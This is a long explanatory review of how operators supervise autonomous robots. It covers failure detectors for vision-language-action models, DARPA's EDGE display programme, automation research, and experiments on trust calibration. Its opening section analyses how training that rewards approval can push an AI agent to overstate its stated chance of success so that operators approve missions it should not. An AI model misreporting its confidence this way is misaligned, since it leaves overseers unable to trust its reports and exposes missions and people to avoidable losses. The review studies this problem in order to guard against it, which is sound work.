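In EmbodiedMonitor, the models could act regardless of the confidence they stated. However, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that when an operator approves only missions with a high stated confidence, training can favour overstating confidence.

In their model, an agent has a true chance of success *p* and states a confidence *r*. The operator approves the task if *r* is at least *t*. Training penalises the agent for inaccurate confidence, using the Brier score, and rewards it for approved tasks. An agent with *p* below *t* can tell the truth, which avoids the penalty but forfeits the reward. Or it can raise its stated confidence to exactly *t*. This pays when

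*w*ₐ*R* > *w*ₖ(*t* − *p*)²,

where *R* is the reward for the task, and *w*ₐ and *w*ₖ are the weights that training gives to autonomy and to accurate confidence.

Suppose *t* is 0.8, *R* is 1 and autonomy has only 1% of the weight of accuracy. The robot then benefits from overstating whenever *p* is above 0.7. A robot with a 75% chance of success would state 0.80, and the operator would approve a mission that loses 0.25 on average. Because the penalty is squared, it is slight for small exaggerations, which are also hard to catch. The number of missions needed to detect an exaggeration grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one of 0.05 would take about 400 missions.

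An operator who knew the weights on accuracy and autonomy could raise the threshold to 0.9. Robots with a true chance of success of at least 0.8 would then exaggerate enough to pass. The others would not, because the loss in accuracy would outweigh the gain in autonomy. The operator would approve the right missions, although a stated 0.9 could mean anything from 0.8 to 0.9. But if autonomy had more than 4% of the weight of accuracy, the threshold would have to be above 1, so no threshold would separate good missions from bad ones.

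The trilemma is that if some of an agent's most useful actions have a chance of success below the operator's threshold, the agent cannot always choose the most useful action, state its true chance of success and act without asking. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the operator refuses an action when the agent honestly reports a low chance of success. The analysis of incentives is more informative but needs stronger assumptions. The agent must know its own chance of success while the operator does not, and its reward must depend on both accurate confidence and approval. The agent need not plan to deceive anyone, because training can reinforce whichever outputs get the most reward. Outside the design conditions, a robot probably won't know its true chance of success, so any incentive to exaggerate would add to its honest mistakes.

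A delivery robot would meet these conditions if its makers trained it both to state its confidence accurately and to complete as many trips as possible without help, and if a dispatcher used that stated confidence to decide which trips to approve. Most current models do not meet them, because the usual training methods do not reward accurate confidence. Lovén and colleagues attribute those models' overconfidence to human raters who prefer answers that sound confident. The results of EmbodiedMonitor are therefore not evidence for the trilemma. The trilemma also does not apply to a score that software calculates from simulated missions, unless someone tunes the calculation to win approval.

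Lovén and colleagues tested the idea on small language models answering arithmetic, factual and coding questions. Their software took up to 32 answers to each question from the main model and selected the one with the highest combined reward. With a large bonus for passing the threshold, the selected answers had a Brier score 41% worse than with no bonus. But the model never learned to exaggerate, because the selection was done by the software, which had access to the correct answers. The experiment confirms that such a reward favours overconfident answers, but it doesn't show that a robot trained on the reward would give them.

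One proposed solution is to have a separate model estimate the chance of success and to give that model no reward for approval. An operator could ask the manufacturer whether it trained the model that estimates confidence this way. The estimate must still be accurate, which is the harder problem in unfamiliar conditions.

### Detecting failure from inside the model

Detectors for vision-language-action models are separate in this sense, because researchers train or calibrate them to recognise failure and do not reward them for letting the robot continue. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes several signals these detectors use, including inconsistent successive actions, unfamiliar observations and the model's internal activity.

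*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a failure detector called VLA-TuG. At each step, a small network combines the robot model's internal activity with information from earlier steps to produce a failure score. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold. The researchers trained the detector on what happened before each failure so that it would learn the signs of trouble, not just the appearance of a robot that has already dropped something.

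They then looked for a threshold that would meet two targets with 90% confidence: a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures detected in time. If the recorded runs did not support both targets, the method refused to give a threshold. The researchers trained 14 versions of the detector for the robot model GR00T N1.7 in simulation, keeping some tasks back from each. With the targets in the table, the method gave a threshold for seven versions. These are their results:

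| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among successful runs (target: at most 20%) | 10.4% | 15.5% |
| Failures detected in time (target: at least 35%) | 58.1% | 37.0% |
| Versions that met the false-alarm target | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Versions that met the detection target | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

A standard method that controls only false alarms always gave a threshold, but on new tasks it met the 20% target in only three of 14 versions. The comparison somewhat favours VLA-TuG, because its results leave out the seven versions for which it gave no threshold. The lack of a threshold is useful to an operator as a warning before deployment. But VLA-TuG uses runs of familiar tasks to determine whether to give a threshold, so a detector that passes can still miss its targets on unfamiliar tasks.

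Suppose the alarm monitors the 70% system from the deployment example, that it cuts the loss from 4 to 1 when it sounds in time during a failing mission, and that a false alarm reduces the value of a successful mission to zero. With the detection rates for new tasks, the average mission would lose about 0.28, compared with 0.50 without the alarm. Even with the rates for familiar tasks, it would lose about 0.05, so the alarm reduces the average loss but doesn't make the mission worth running.

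On a real robot arm, VLA-TuG detected 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on new ones, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from zero to 40%. An alarm that went off at random would score about 20% at most, so the detector was not much better than chance on new tasks. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grip, which could help an operator decide what to do. For skills missing from its training, its first prediction was right 20% of the time, averaged over failure types, compared with 14% by chance.

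*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare a failure detector for new conditions by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. Thresholds set under the original conditions become unreliable when new conditions change the pattern of failure scores. Detection improved in all four tests, two in simulation and two on a real robot. As with assumption checkers, this approach helps most with changes that someone thought to include.

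An operator could instead recalibrate the detector in the new conditions. Training VLA-TuG takes about seven seconds and setting its threshold takes milliseconds, but each threshold in the simulated tests relied on 158 to 209 recorded runs, including at least 92 failures. Few operators could let a real machine fail that many times. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that needs no recorded failures, which makes it easier to set up somewhere new. But without recorded failures from the new conditions, the operator could not measure how many the detector would miss.

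## Displays that show how close a system is to its limits

After a failure alarm sounds, an operator has to work out what is wrong and what the robot can still do. In 2021 DARPA announced a programme called Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility, or EDGE, to help engineers design displays for such moments. Its manager, Bart Russell, explains in DARPA's *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021) that designers try to reduce operators' workload, and that the easiest way is to give them less information. This is fine while the system behaves as planned, but it leaves the operator with too little information when the system doesn't.

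DARPA's call for research proposals, *Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE)* (2021), gives the example of a pilot's display that shows every enemy as a red icon. The display does not show how certain the classification is or how reliable the sensors are, so the pilot becomes a "slow, uninformed actuator". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position, since their screen did not show how little evidence supported the missile symbol.

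### Three things to show

DARPA wanted displays to show how the system works, how close it is to its performance limits, and the conditions around it. Its announcement describes displays that show whether the system is in its "comfort zone" or near the limits of its speed or range.

Suppose a drone is 12 km from base with 25 minutes (1,500 seconds) of battery left, and it always flies at 15 metres per second relative to the air. Against a headwind of *w* metres per second, the flight home takes

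12,000 / (15 − *w*) seconds.

The flight home takes about 13 minutes in still air and 20 minutes in a headwind of 5 metres per second. The drone can get home only if the headwind is 7 metres per second or less. A battery gauge would show 25 minutes in any wind. A better display would show the limit, 7, next to the current headwind, 5. Calculating that limit takes all three kinds of information: how the system works (its fixed airspeed), its status (the battery charge) and the surrounding conditions (the wind). An operator deciding whether to launch could do the same calculation with the forecast wind.

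A display can show the distance to a limit only if someone knows the limit. Ingenuity's engineers could calculate how much thrust margin the helicopter would lose in thinner air, but they did not know how much ground texture it needed. Known limits also depend on assumptions. If ice on the propellers made the drone use more power, the true limit would fall below 7, but the displayed limit would not change.

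### Stretching at the limits

The programme takes its name from the theory of *graceful extensibility* by David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people and machines work together. In SpaceDaily's *Raytheon Intelligence and Space to improve human machine teaming* (2022), a member of one research team describes graceful extensibility as the ability of a system to adapt when surprises push it to its boundaries. The "system" here includes both the people and the machine.

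Woods starts from the fact that every system has finite resources in a changing world, so even a well-planned system will eventually meet something its designers didn't anticipate. How well it copes then depends on its *capacity for manoeuvre*, the room it has left to respond. A system that has used up this capacity is *saturated*. A *brittle* system performs well until it reaches a boundary and then fails suddenly. Graceful degradation, a more familiar goal in engineering, means losing functions gradually, whereas graceful extensibility means finding extra capacity, often by getting help from others before saturation.

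Waymo's remote assistance staff had spare capacity in small power cuts, but during the San Francisco power cut, thousands of dark traffic signals overwhelmed them with requests. A display comparing the growing queue with the number of requests they could handle would have shown managers how much capacity was left.

DARPA's example is Gemini VIII, a 1966 space flight on which a faulty thruster sent the capsule into a dangerous spin. Neil Armstrong knew the spacecraft well enough to shut down the main thrusters and stop the spin with a separate set meant for re-entry. This saved the crew's lives, but they had to come home early because he had used fuel reserved for the return. DARPA nevertheless writes that he saved the mission.

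### The planned tools and tests

EDGE's tools were for the engineers who design displays. One would predict, before anyone built a system, how much its operator would have to keep track of and what errors they would make. Another would help designers combine methods of presenting information without conflicts, such as a spatial sound that drowns out an alarm. The third was a test setting, or "breadboard", that researchers could quickly rearrange to resemble a ship, aircraft or vehicle. DARPA planned three phases over four years, with these targets:

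| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to model a new system | 1 month | 2 weeks | 3 days |
| Accuracy in predicting operators' performance | 75% | 85% | 95% |
| Time to rearrange the virtual test setting | 3 weeks | 1 week | 1 day |

In every test, one operator would command a simulated mission from their own vehicle while managing up to four autonomous ones, without steering them directly. Each mission would last 30 to 45 minutes and include a problem, such as a sensor giving many false readings or civilians appearing where nobody expected them. The researchers would measure how accurately operators understood the situation, with a target of 90%, and a panel would judge how well the operators adapted.

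These tests would have come closer to the operator's problem than a questionnaire about whether a display is clear. But a volunteer in a short test probably expects trouble more than an officer on a routine patrol does. The tests also could not include a surprise that nobody foresaw, because the testers had to think of each one.

DARPA's partners built at least some of the tools. Charles River Analytics' *PERCEPTS* describes software that scores early designs on how well they support situation awareness and suggests changes, and DARPA's *EDGE* lists the programme as complete, but neither gives results. It is unclear whether the second and third phases took place, and there appear to be no published findings on whether the tools met their targets or helped operators adapt. Secrecy may be one reason, since DARPA expected to require some teams to get permission before publishing.

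### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Without results from EDGE, the case for its premise depends on earlier research. DARPA cites a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, whose main finding was that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom worked on the meta-analysis, call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder.

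Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The meta-analysis counted a system as more automated if it did more of these things or left less of each to the person. It ranked the systems in each experiment by how automated they were and again by how well people did with them, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. It then compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is +1 if they have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

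| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Results varied between experiments more than the averages show. Only five of the nine experiments found worse performance after a failure, and two of the 11 found better situation awareness with more automation. The effect looked much stronger when experiments compared automation that only informs people with automation that also chooses actions. In that comparison, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure appears to come from just two experiments.

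DARPA's claim that failures are "proportionally catastrophic" to the level of automation goes further than the data, which are rankings and don't measure how much worse one system did than another. An experiment could score −1 whether people with more automation reacted half a second later or crashed.

The meta-analysis is also indirect evidence about displays, because it compared amounts of automation. The researchers checked whether the type of display mattered and found no relationship, but they had too few experiments to rule one out. In the failures they studied, the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. Outside the design conditions, the automation may instead keep running on a false assumption, as HAKUTO-R's did. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues supports DARPA's premise more directly, because showing an agent's uncertainty helped operators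 reject bad proposals.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Only one of the other four measured performance after a failure. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and more automation made no significant difference to their performance.

Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, in which licensed nuclear power crews followed procedures in a full simulator with four levels of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that situation awareness rose with more automation, and that they did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

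Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The study had only eight crews and did not measure routine performance. It tested awareness by asking crews which readings were important, not what the readings were. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The failure was in a valve, and the automated procedures kept working.

The last objection matters less for an operator outside the design conditions, who also needs to know what happens when the surroundings go wrong while the automation still works. The small sample is a bigger problem, because a study of eight crews could easily miss a moderate effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex real work. The meta-analysis is a good reason to test how people cope when a highly automated system fails, but operators can't use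 it to predict how much worse a failure will be.

### The Lion Air crash

DARPA's main real-world example is the Lion Air crash of October 2018, in which a Boeing 737 MAX fell into the sea off Indonesia. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing it down. The crew could feel the aircraft pitching down but had no reason to suspect MCAS, which they had never heard of because Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual or covered it in their training.

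MCAS was doing roughly what its designers had programmed it to do with that sensor reading, although DARPA's announcement says automated systems "failed in flight" in such crashes. The false assumption was about the input, as it was with HAKUTO-R's filter.

The accident supports DARPA's premise, because the pilots lacked basic information about how the system worked. It also supports the opposite worry, that too much information can hinder a crew. In the passage DARPA quotes from the Indonesian accident report, multiple alerts increased the crew's workload and obscured the problem. The pilots had plenty of information about the effects of the fault but not about its cause.

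Boeing told airlines about MCAS the following month, but describing the software was not enough to prevent a second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, after another sensor fault. A cockpit display showing that MCAS was moving the tail, and which sensor it was using, might have helped more. The aircraft had a second sensor that disagreed with the first, but MCAS used only one.

### Adding information without overloading people

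Russell accepts that an overloaded person cannot make good decisions. EDGE's contractors also had to balance workload against awareness. In SpaceDaily's report, the leader of the defence company Raytheon's team says its aims include reducing operators' workload and increasing the number of robots each person controls. Controlling more robots could use up whatever attention the reduced workload freed.

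Suppose an operator has five vehicles with 12 gauges each, and each gauge gives a false warning once every ten hours. Together, the 60 gauges would give six false warnings an hour, or between four and five in a 45-minute mission. If the operator spends a second on each gauge, checking them all takes a minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at the Tornado.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend organising data without reducing it, so that people can see the overall picture and the details together. A designer could show the smallest margin for each of the five vehicles, with that vehicle's other gauges grouped beneath it. The operator would then start with five figures instead of 60 and could still find out why one was low.

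This guideline is one of 14 drawn from 120 articles and revised after feedback from two groups of practitioners. Another is to use simple icons and pop-up messages for predictable conditions, and graphs that are always visible for complex, uncertain ones. Constant graphs make sense outside the design conditions because a designer has to decide beforehand what will trigger a pop-up. An operator watching a graph of battery use may notice an odd trend that nobody wrote a rule for.

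Jalaeian and colleagues also warn against making a display too forceful, since a misleading interruption can make people perform worse than having none. They consider even filtering out "irrelevant" data moderately forceful, because the software may be wrong about what is relevant. But a quiet display can fail too, as with the Tesla alert that lost its chime, and an operator managing four other vehicles will often be looking elsewhere.

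Displays can use touch as well as or instead of vision. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared displays for people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. Participants rated their awareness higher with touch cues, with or without a visual display, than with a visual display alone, and the touch cues did not increase workload. These self-ratings may be inaccurate, because people can feel well informed while misunderstanding the situation.

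Extra information can also make a wrong conclusion look well supported, as more detail about the likely "ghost track" might have done before the F/A-18's loss. An operator may also check less carefully when a display seems thorough. To address this, Jalaeian and colleagues ask designers to show how a system's interpretation differs from the world, even when the system cannot detect the difference itself. One method is to display the data the system is using beside other available data. Patriot's display could have shown the track beside another radar's picture, and the 737 MAX's could have shown both sensors' readings.

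Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend always showing which mode a system is in and what it will do in that mode. In the F/A-18 case, a few words beside the command to ready a launcher could have warned the tactical director that the launcher would fire at once. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines still need testing in practice. Their advice is plausible, but as with EDGE's tools, there is no published evidence that it improves operators' decisions.

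## Experiments on trust when a system's reliability changes

EDGE produced no published evidence on whether better displays help operators, but other researchers have tested how people respond to information about a system's reliability. Some made the system less reliable partway through the experiment. The results often seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things.

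### Stated trust, reliance and correct reliance

*Stated trust* is what people report when a researcher asks them. *Reliance* is what they do with the system. *Correct reliance* means using the system when it is good enough for the task and not using it otherwise. Suppose two operators each consider the same 100 missions, and the system is good enough for 50 of them:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
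|---|---|---|
| Sends the system on suitable missions | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sends the system on unsuitable missions | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Reliance | 90% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 50% | 90% |

A researcher who measured only reliance might praise a display that made people behave like A. Both operators might also give the same answers on a questionnaire about trust. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. One reason is that people compare the machine with themselves. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, treat a decision to delegate as a sign that someone trusts the machine more than their own ability. Two people who trust a drone equally may therefore use it differently if one is better at the job.

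### Explaining why a system makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

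The explanation raised both trust and reliance. This helped when the aid was reliable, because students would otherwise have ignored good advice, but the effect was the same when the aid did not deserve more trust. Knowing the reason for a mistake can make it seem understandable without showing how often it will happen. Suppose an aid mistakes tree stumps for soldiers. This hardly matters in a meadow, but on a hillside where the trees were recently cut down, the aid could be wrong most of the time. An operator who knows about this error also needs to know how many stumps there are in the new terrain.

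*CRiDiT* reports a similar pattern among 15 people who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden researcher sometimes added flaws to the chatbot's answers and sometimes had it correct or explain them. Software estimated each person's trust from their ratings and from whether they accepted the answers. Explanations that added background without correcting anything raised the estimate in seven of ten cases. In four of the ten, the software had already classified the person as overtrusting, and the estimate rose further in three of those. The numbers are very small and the researcher chose when to intervene, but the results don't support the idea that explaining a system makes people more cautious.

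### Keeping the system's confidence up to date

In an experiment published in 2006, McGuirl and Sarter had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots who saw the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the network's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working.

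This is evidence that pilots relied on the network correctly, since a stall is a bad outcome whatever the pilot thinks of the network. It probably helped that the experiment used "confidence" to mean, as Cancro and colleagues explain, how closely the present case matched the network's training data. The display warned pilots when the network was outside the conditions it had learned from, which its overall success rate could not do.

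Cancro and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who used "confidence" to mean past performance. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhang's confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but did not by themselves improve their joint decisions with the model. One factor was whether people had enough knowledge that the model lacked. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could watch how the aircraft responded, so they had independent evidence when the network's confidence was low. An operator who can see only the system's own output would be less able to use a low-confidence warning.

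In an earlier icing experiment by Sarter and colleagues, accurate information from a decision aid helped pilots, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did without an aid. The harm was greatest when the icing was unfamiliar, and when the aid recommended actions instead of showing the state of the aircraft. A display of the aircraft's state leaves more of the reasoning to the pilot, who may then notice an inconsistency.

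Nizri and colleagues tested whether more accurate probabilities change what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing a prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Participants learned the outcome each time and rated their trust in the system. Some groups saw a neural network's original probabilities and others saw a statistically corrected version.

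The correction made little difference to stated trust or to how closely people's actions followed the predictions. But the original probabilities were already fairly good, with an average error of about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans. The robots' first forecasts in the EmbodiedMonitor experiments were off by 14 to 55 points. Measuring how closely actions followed predictions was also a poor test of the correction, because the correction never reversed the order of two predictions. Someone who became more likely to cancel as the forecast rose would behave much the same with or without it. The result therefore doesn't show that an operator can ignore large errors in a robot's stated chance of success.

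A further adjustment did change people's actions. It used *prospect theory*, an account of how people judge risks, which holds that they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. With the researchers' settings, a stated 80% feels like about 68%. They compensated by changing each probability *p* to

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ᵏ, with *k* ≈ 1.41.

When the researchers applied this to the corrected probabilities, people's actions followed the predictions more closely in both experiments, although their stated trust still did not change.

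This adjustment could be dangerous when an operator is deciding whether to deploy a system. The formula turns a 70% chance of success into about 85%. With the 80% threshold from the earlier example, an operator who took the displayed number literally would deploy a system whose actual chance of success is too low. Nizri and colleagues also describe an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated confidence improved people's accuracy. Exaggeration can help people who too rarely follow good advice, but in new conditions nobody may know whether the advice is good.

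### Showing the system's reasoning

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether explanations prevent complacency. In two US Army experiments, participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles and changed its route when necessary. A software agent suggested alternative routes and was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how much of its reasoning the agent showed, and counted how often participants accepted its wrong suggestions.

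In one experiment, participants had information about the convoy's current route but not about the suggested alternative. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the researchers added ambiguous information, participants became more complacent again, they performed worse, and their trust was less well calibrated. In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the reasoning had little effect on complacency, while differences between individuals had a larger effect.

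A likely explanation is that the reasoning helped when it supplied information participants lacked. Those who knew nothing else about the alternative route could use the agent's reasons to judge it, while those who had information about both routes could compare them directly. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that an explanation has value only if it improves a particular decision. The ambiguous information may have made suggestions harder to judge, and so made people more inclined to accept them.

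*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment that measured how much pilots checked software's recommendations. Twelve airline pilots worked as ground operators who had to divert several aircraft under time pressure. The software recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, either with no explanation, with the chance of landing at the first attempt, or with both that chance and the reasons for it.

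Stated trust was highest when pilots saw the reasons and lowest when they had no explanation. Pilots looked up the weather reports or landing charts behind a recommendation 62% to 65% of the time without an explanation, but only 28% to 44% of the time when they saw the probability, or the probability and reasons. The paper's abstract reports that explanations also made pilots more likely to accept the recommendations, but that difference was not statistically significant.

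Less checking was harmless in this experiment because the software always recommended the best option according to its own risk calculations. But if new conditions led it to make errors that any check would expose, pilots checking at the same rates would miss 35% to 38% of them without an explanation and 56% to 72% with one.

The probabilities also helped pilots decide where to direct their effort. The table shows how often they looked into airports other than the one the software recommended:

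| Recommended landing | No explanation | Probability | Probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |

With no explanation, pilots searched about equally often whether the risk was high or low. When shown the probability, they searched about half as often when the risk was low and kept searching when it was high. The reasons added almost nothing to this effect. Searching less when the risk is low is a sensible way to save time if the software's probabilities are accurate, but if they are too optimistic for the conditions, pilots will search least where the software has underestimated the risk.

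The NASA and Army results are therefore compatible. Wright and colleagues used an agent that made mistakes and measured whether people caught them, while Sadler and colleagues measured how much people checked software that had no planned mistakes. Neither experiment tested what happens when an agent that has always given good reasons starts to rely on a false assumption.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

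Okamura and Yamada tested how people respond when a system suddenly becomes less reliable. Participants used their home computers to fly a simulated drone along a road and inspect 22 places for potholes. At each one, they could let the drone judge the picture or judge it themselves. In fair weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. After six inspections, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell to 50%. The screen went dark and foggy, thunder sounded, and a gauge showed the drop in reliability.

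The researchers had told participants that weather could affect the drone and that people doing the job themselves were right about 75% of the time. Even so, the 28 people who received no further help inspected 15% of the pictures themselves in fair weather and 22% during the storm, which was not a significant increase. People who inspected pictures themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time.

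Okamura and Yamada suggest that people saw the gauge but had not yet worked out what it meant for their choices. Some people may also have used the drone because the time limit rushed them, rather than because they overtrusted it. The researchers expected each inspection to take 10 seconds with the drone and 15 by hand, plus 10 to reach the next place. At that pace, using the drone in fair weather and doing the other 16 inspections by hand would have taken about 520 seconds, and the limit was 510. But hurry can't be the whole explanation, because other participants had the same time limit and switched much more often after a prompt.

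The gauge seems to have worked less well than the confidence display in the icing experiment. The pilots were trained, flew many approaches and could tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response was working. Okamura and Yamada's participants had only a few minutes with the drone and never learned which of its answers were wrong. The researchers withheld this information because an operator inspecting a distant road would not have it either.

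People find it easier to judge a system when they see its results. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, participants saw every outcome, and the group whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes gave the lowest trust ratings. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that trust depends on both the accuracy people are told about and the accuracy they observe. Without such feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them, according to *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021). This is risky outside the design conditions, because fog that misleads the system may mislead the operator in the same way, and their agreement would then reassure the operator without showing that the system is right.

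Even complete feedback can take a long time to change someone's mind. Suppose a person judges the drone by its average over every result so far, and stops using it when that average falls below their own success rate of 75%. After *N* results at 90%, they would need more than

*N* × (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.6*N*

results at 50% before they stopped. That is four after six good-weather inspections, but more than 60 after 100. An experienced operator who judged the drone this way would take longer to adapt than a beginner, and would do better to start a new average whenever conditions change.

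In *CRiDiT*, the hidden researcher's interventions lowered the chatbot's score 25 times, and the estimate of the person's trust did not change after 16 of those drops. This happened with both experts in the subject and non-experts, even though the screen showed the score. The researcher assigned the scores by judgment, so some drops may have been too small to justify a change in trust.

Most experiments on AI advice don't test changes in reliability. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) point out that researchers usually split one dataset at random, using part to train the model and the rest to test it with people. The test cases then resemble the training cases, which is the best situation for the model. In such experiments, people working with AI seldom do better than the AI alone.

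Testing people only on familiar cases can make human judgment look less useful than it would be in new conditions. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and a model is right 95% of the time on familiar cases. A person who overrules the model at random will usually make the result worse. If the model is right only 70% of the time on unfamiliar cases, the same person will usually improve the result. Liu and colleagues therefore tested people on both kinds of case. They also let people interact with the explanations, for example by changing a case to see how the prediction would change. They report that this interaction improved performance only to a limited extent and may have reinforced people's existing biases.

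### Detecting overtrust and prompting the user

Okamura and Yamada's main interest was in software that notices when someone relies on a system too much. They define overtrust by two conditions:

- the person expects the system to do better than they would themselves, and
- the person would in fact do better than the system.

The software can't see what people expect, but it can infer this from their choices. During the storm, it gave a prompt when someone chose the drone after also choosing it in at least one of the previous two inspections. Four groups each received a different kind of prompt:

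| Prompt | Inspected by hand, fair weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four prompts led people to do significantly more inspections themselves. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. It was the only prompt that referred to what the person had just done, while the others were general signs of trouble.

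The prompts had a less certain effect on accuracy. Differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although people who saw the message were significantly better at telling damaged road from undamaged road than those with no prompt. The accuracy figures are about what the change in behaviour should produce. If people are right 86% of the time and the drone 50%, doing 22% of the inspections by hand gives an expected accuracy of 58%, and doing 63% by hand gives 73%. The experiment was probably too small to confirm a difference of that size. The researchers excluded 78 of the 194 participants because they flew off the route and ran out of time.

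A more serious limitation is that the researchers set the drone's reliability, so the software had the correct value. A real system would have to estimate its own reliability in the new conditions. If its estimate stayed at 90% after its actual reliability had fallen, it would not prompt anyone. Okamura and Yamada's framework also covers undertrust, so the same system could classify a sensible operator as too cautious and encourage them to rely on it more.

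*CRiDiT* shows how this could happen. Its software took the chatbot's initial score, 0.925, from a general test of the underlying language model. Participants' initial trust was between 0.54 and 0.75, so the software classified all 15 as undertrusting before they had seen any answers. Its standard message for undertrust included "You can rely on it to improve efficiency." Nobody had tested the chatbot on the study's tasks, so the participants' caution may have been justified.

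*CRiDiT* also lacked an effective remedy for overtrust. Its standard warning was to check the output carefully because the system could make mistakes. When this warning was used alone, the trust estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases of overtrust. The software's rules called for explanations in cases of overtrust, but these tended to raise trust. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the researcher used them, but by raising the chatbot's score. People's trust rose in three of those cases.

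An operator who can't improve the machine has to rely on it less, for example by giving it an easier task or supervising it more closely. *CRiDiT* did not test any such intervention. It notes that trust researchers have concentrated on persuading people to use good systems, while others have developed most of the methods for reducing reliance.

Timing and frequency may explain the contrast with Okamura and Yamada's written message, which appeared immediately after a doubtful choice. *CRiDiT*'s warning was general, and under the intended settings its software would have classified trust as too high or too low at 103 of the 144 recorded steps. A person who sees a message most of the time has little reason to think it signals a change. Forsey-Smerek, in *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, likewise found that people considered prompts less useful when they appeared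 too often.

Forsey-Smerek tested prompts that appeared when a change in the task or surroundings affected how much people should trust the system. Most of the 64 participants described the prompts as helpful but not necessary. Problems with running the experiment made it impossible to tell whether the prompts improved how well people calibrated their trust. Inaccurate ideas about how the system worked affected this calibration, which suggests that a short prompt can't replace training.

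Still, prompts based on a change in the situation suit a decision to deploy better than prompts based on behaviour. Okamura and Yamada's software could respond only after a person had relied on the drone at least twice during the storm. That delay is acceptable when looking for potholes, but an operator sending a vehicle on a single dangerous mission might lose it before the software had enough data to respond. A prompt based on the weather forecast could appear before launch.

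*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes another approach, the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. It predicts how likely someone is to rely on a system with and without a display of the system's confidence, and compares the two to decide when to show the display. This should reduce the work of monitoring a display that usually doesn't matter. But the software must have learned how people respond, and people may respond differently in conditions that are new to both them and the software.

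### Who took part and what they risked

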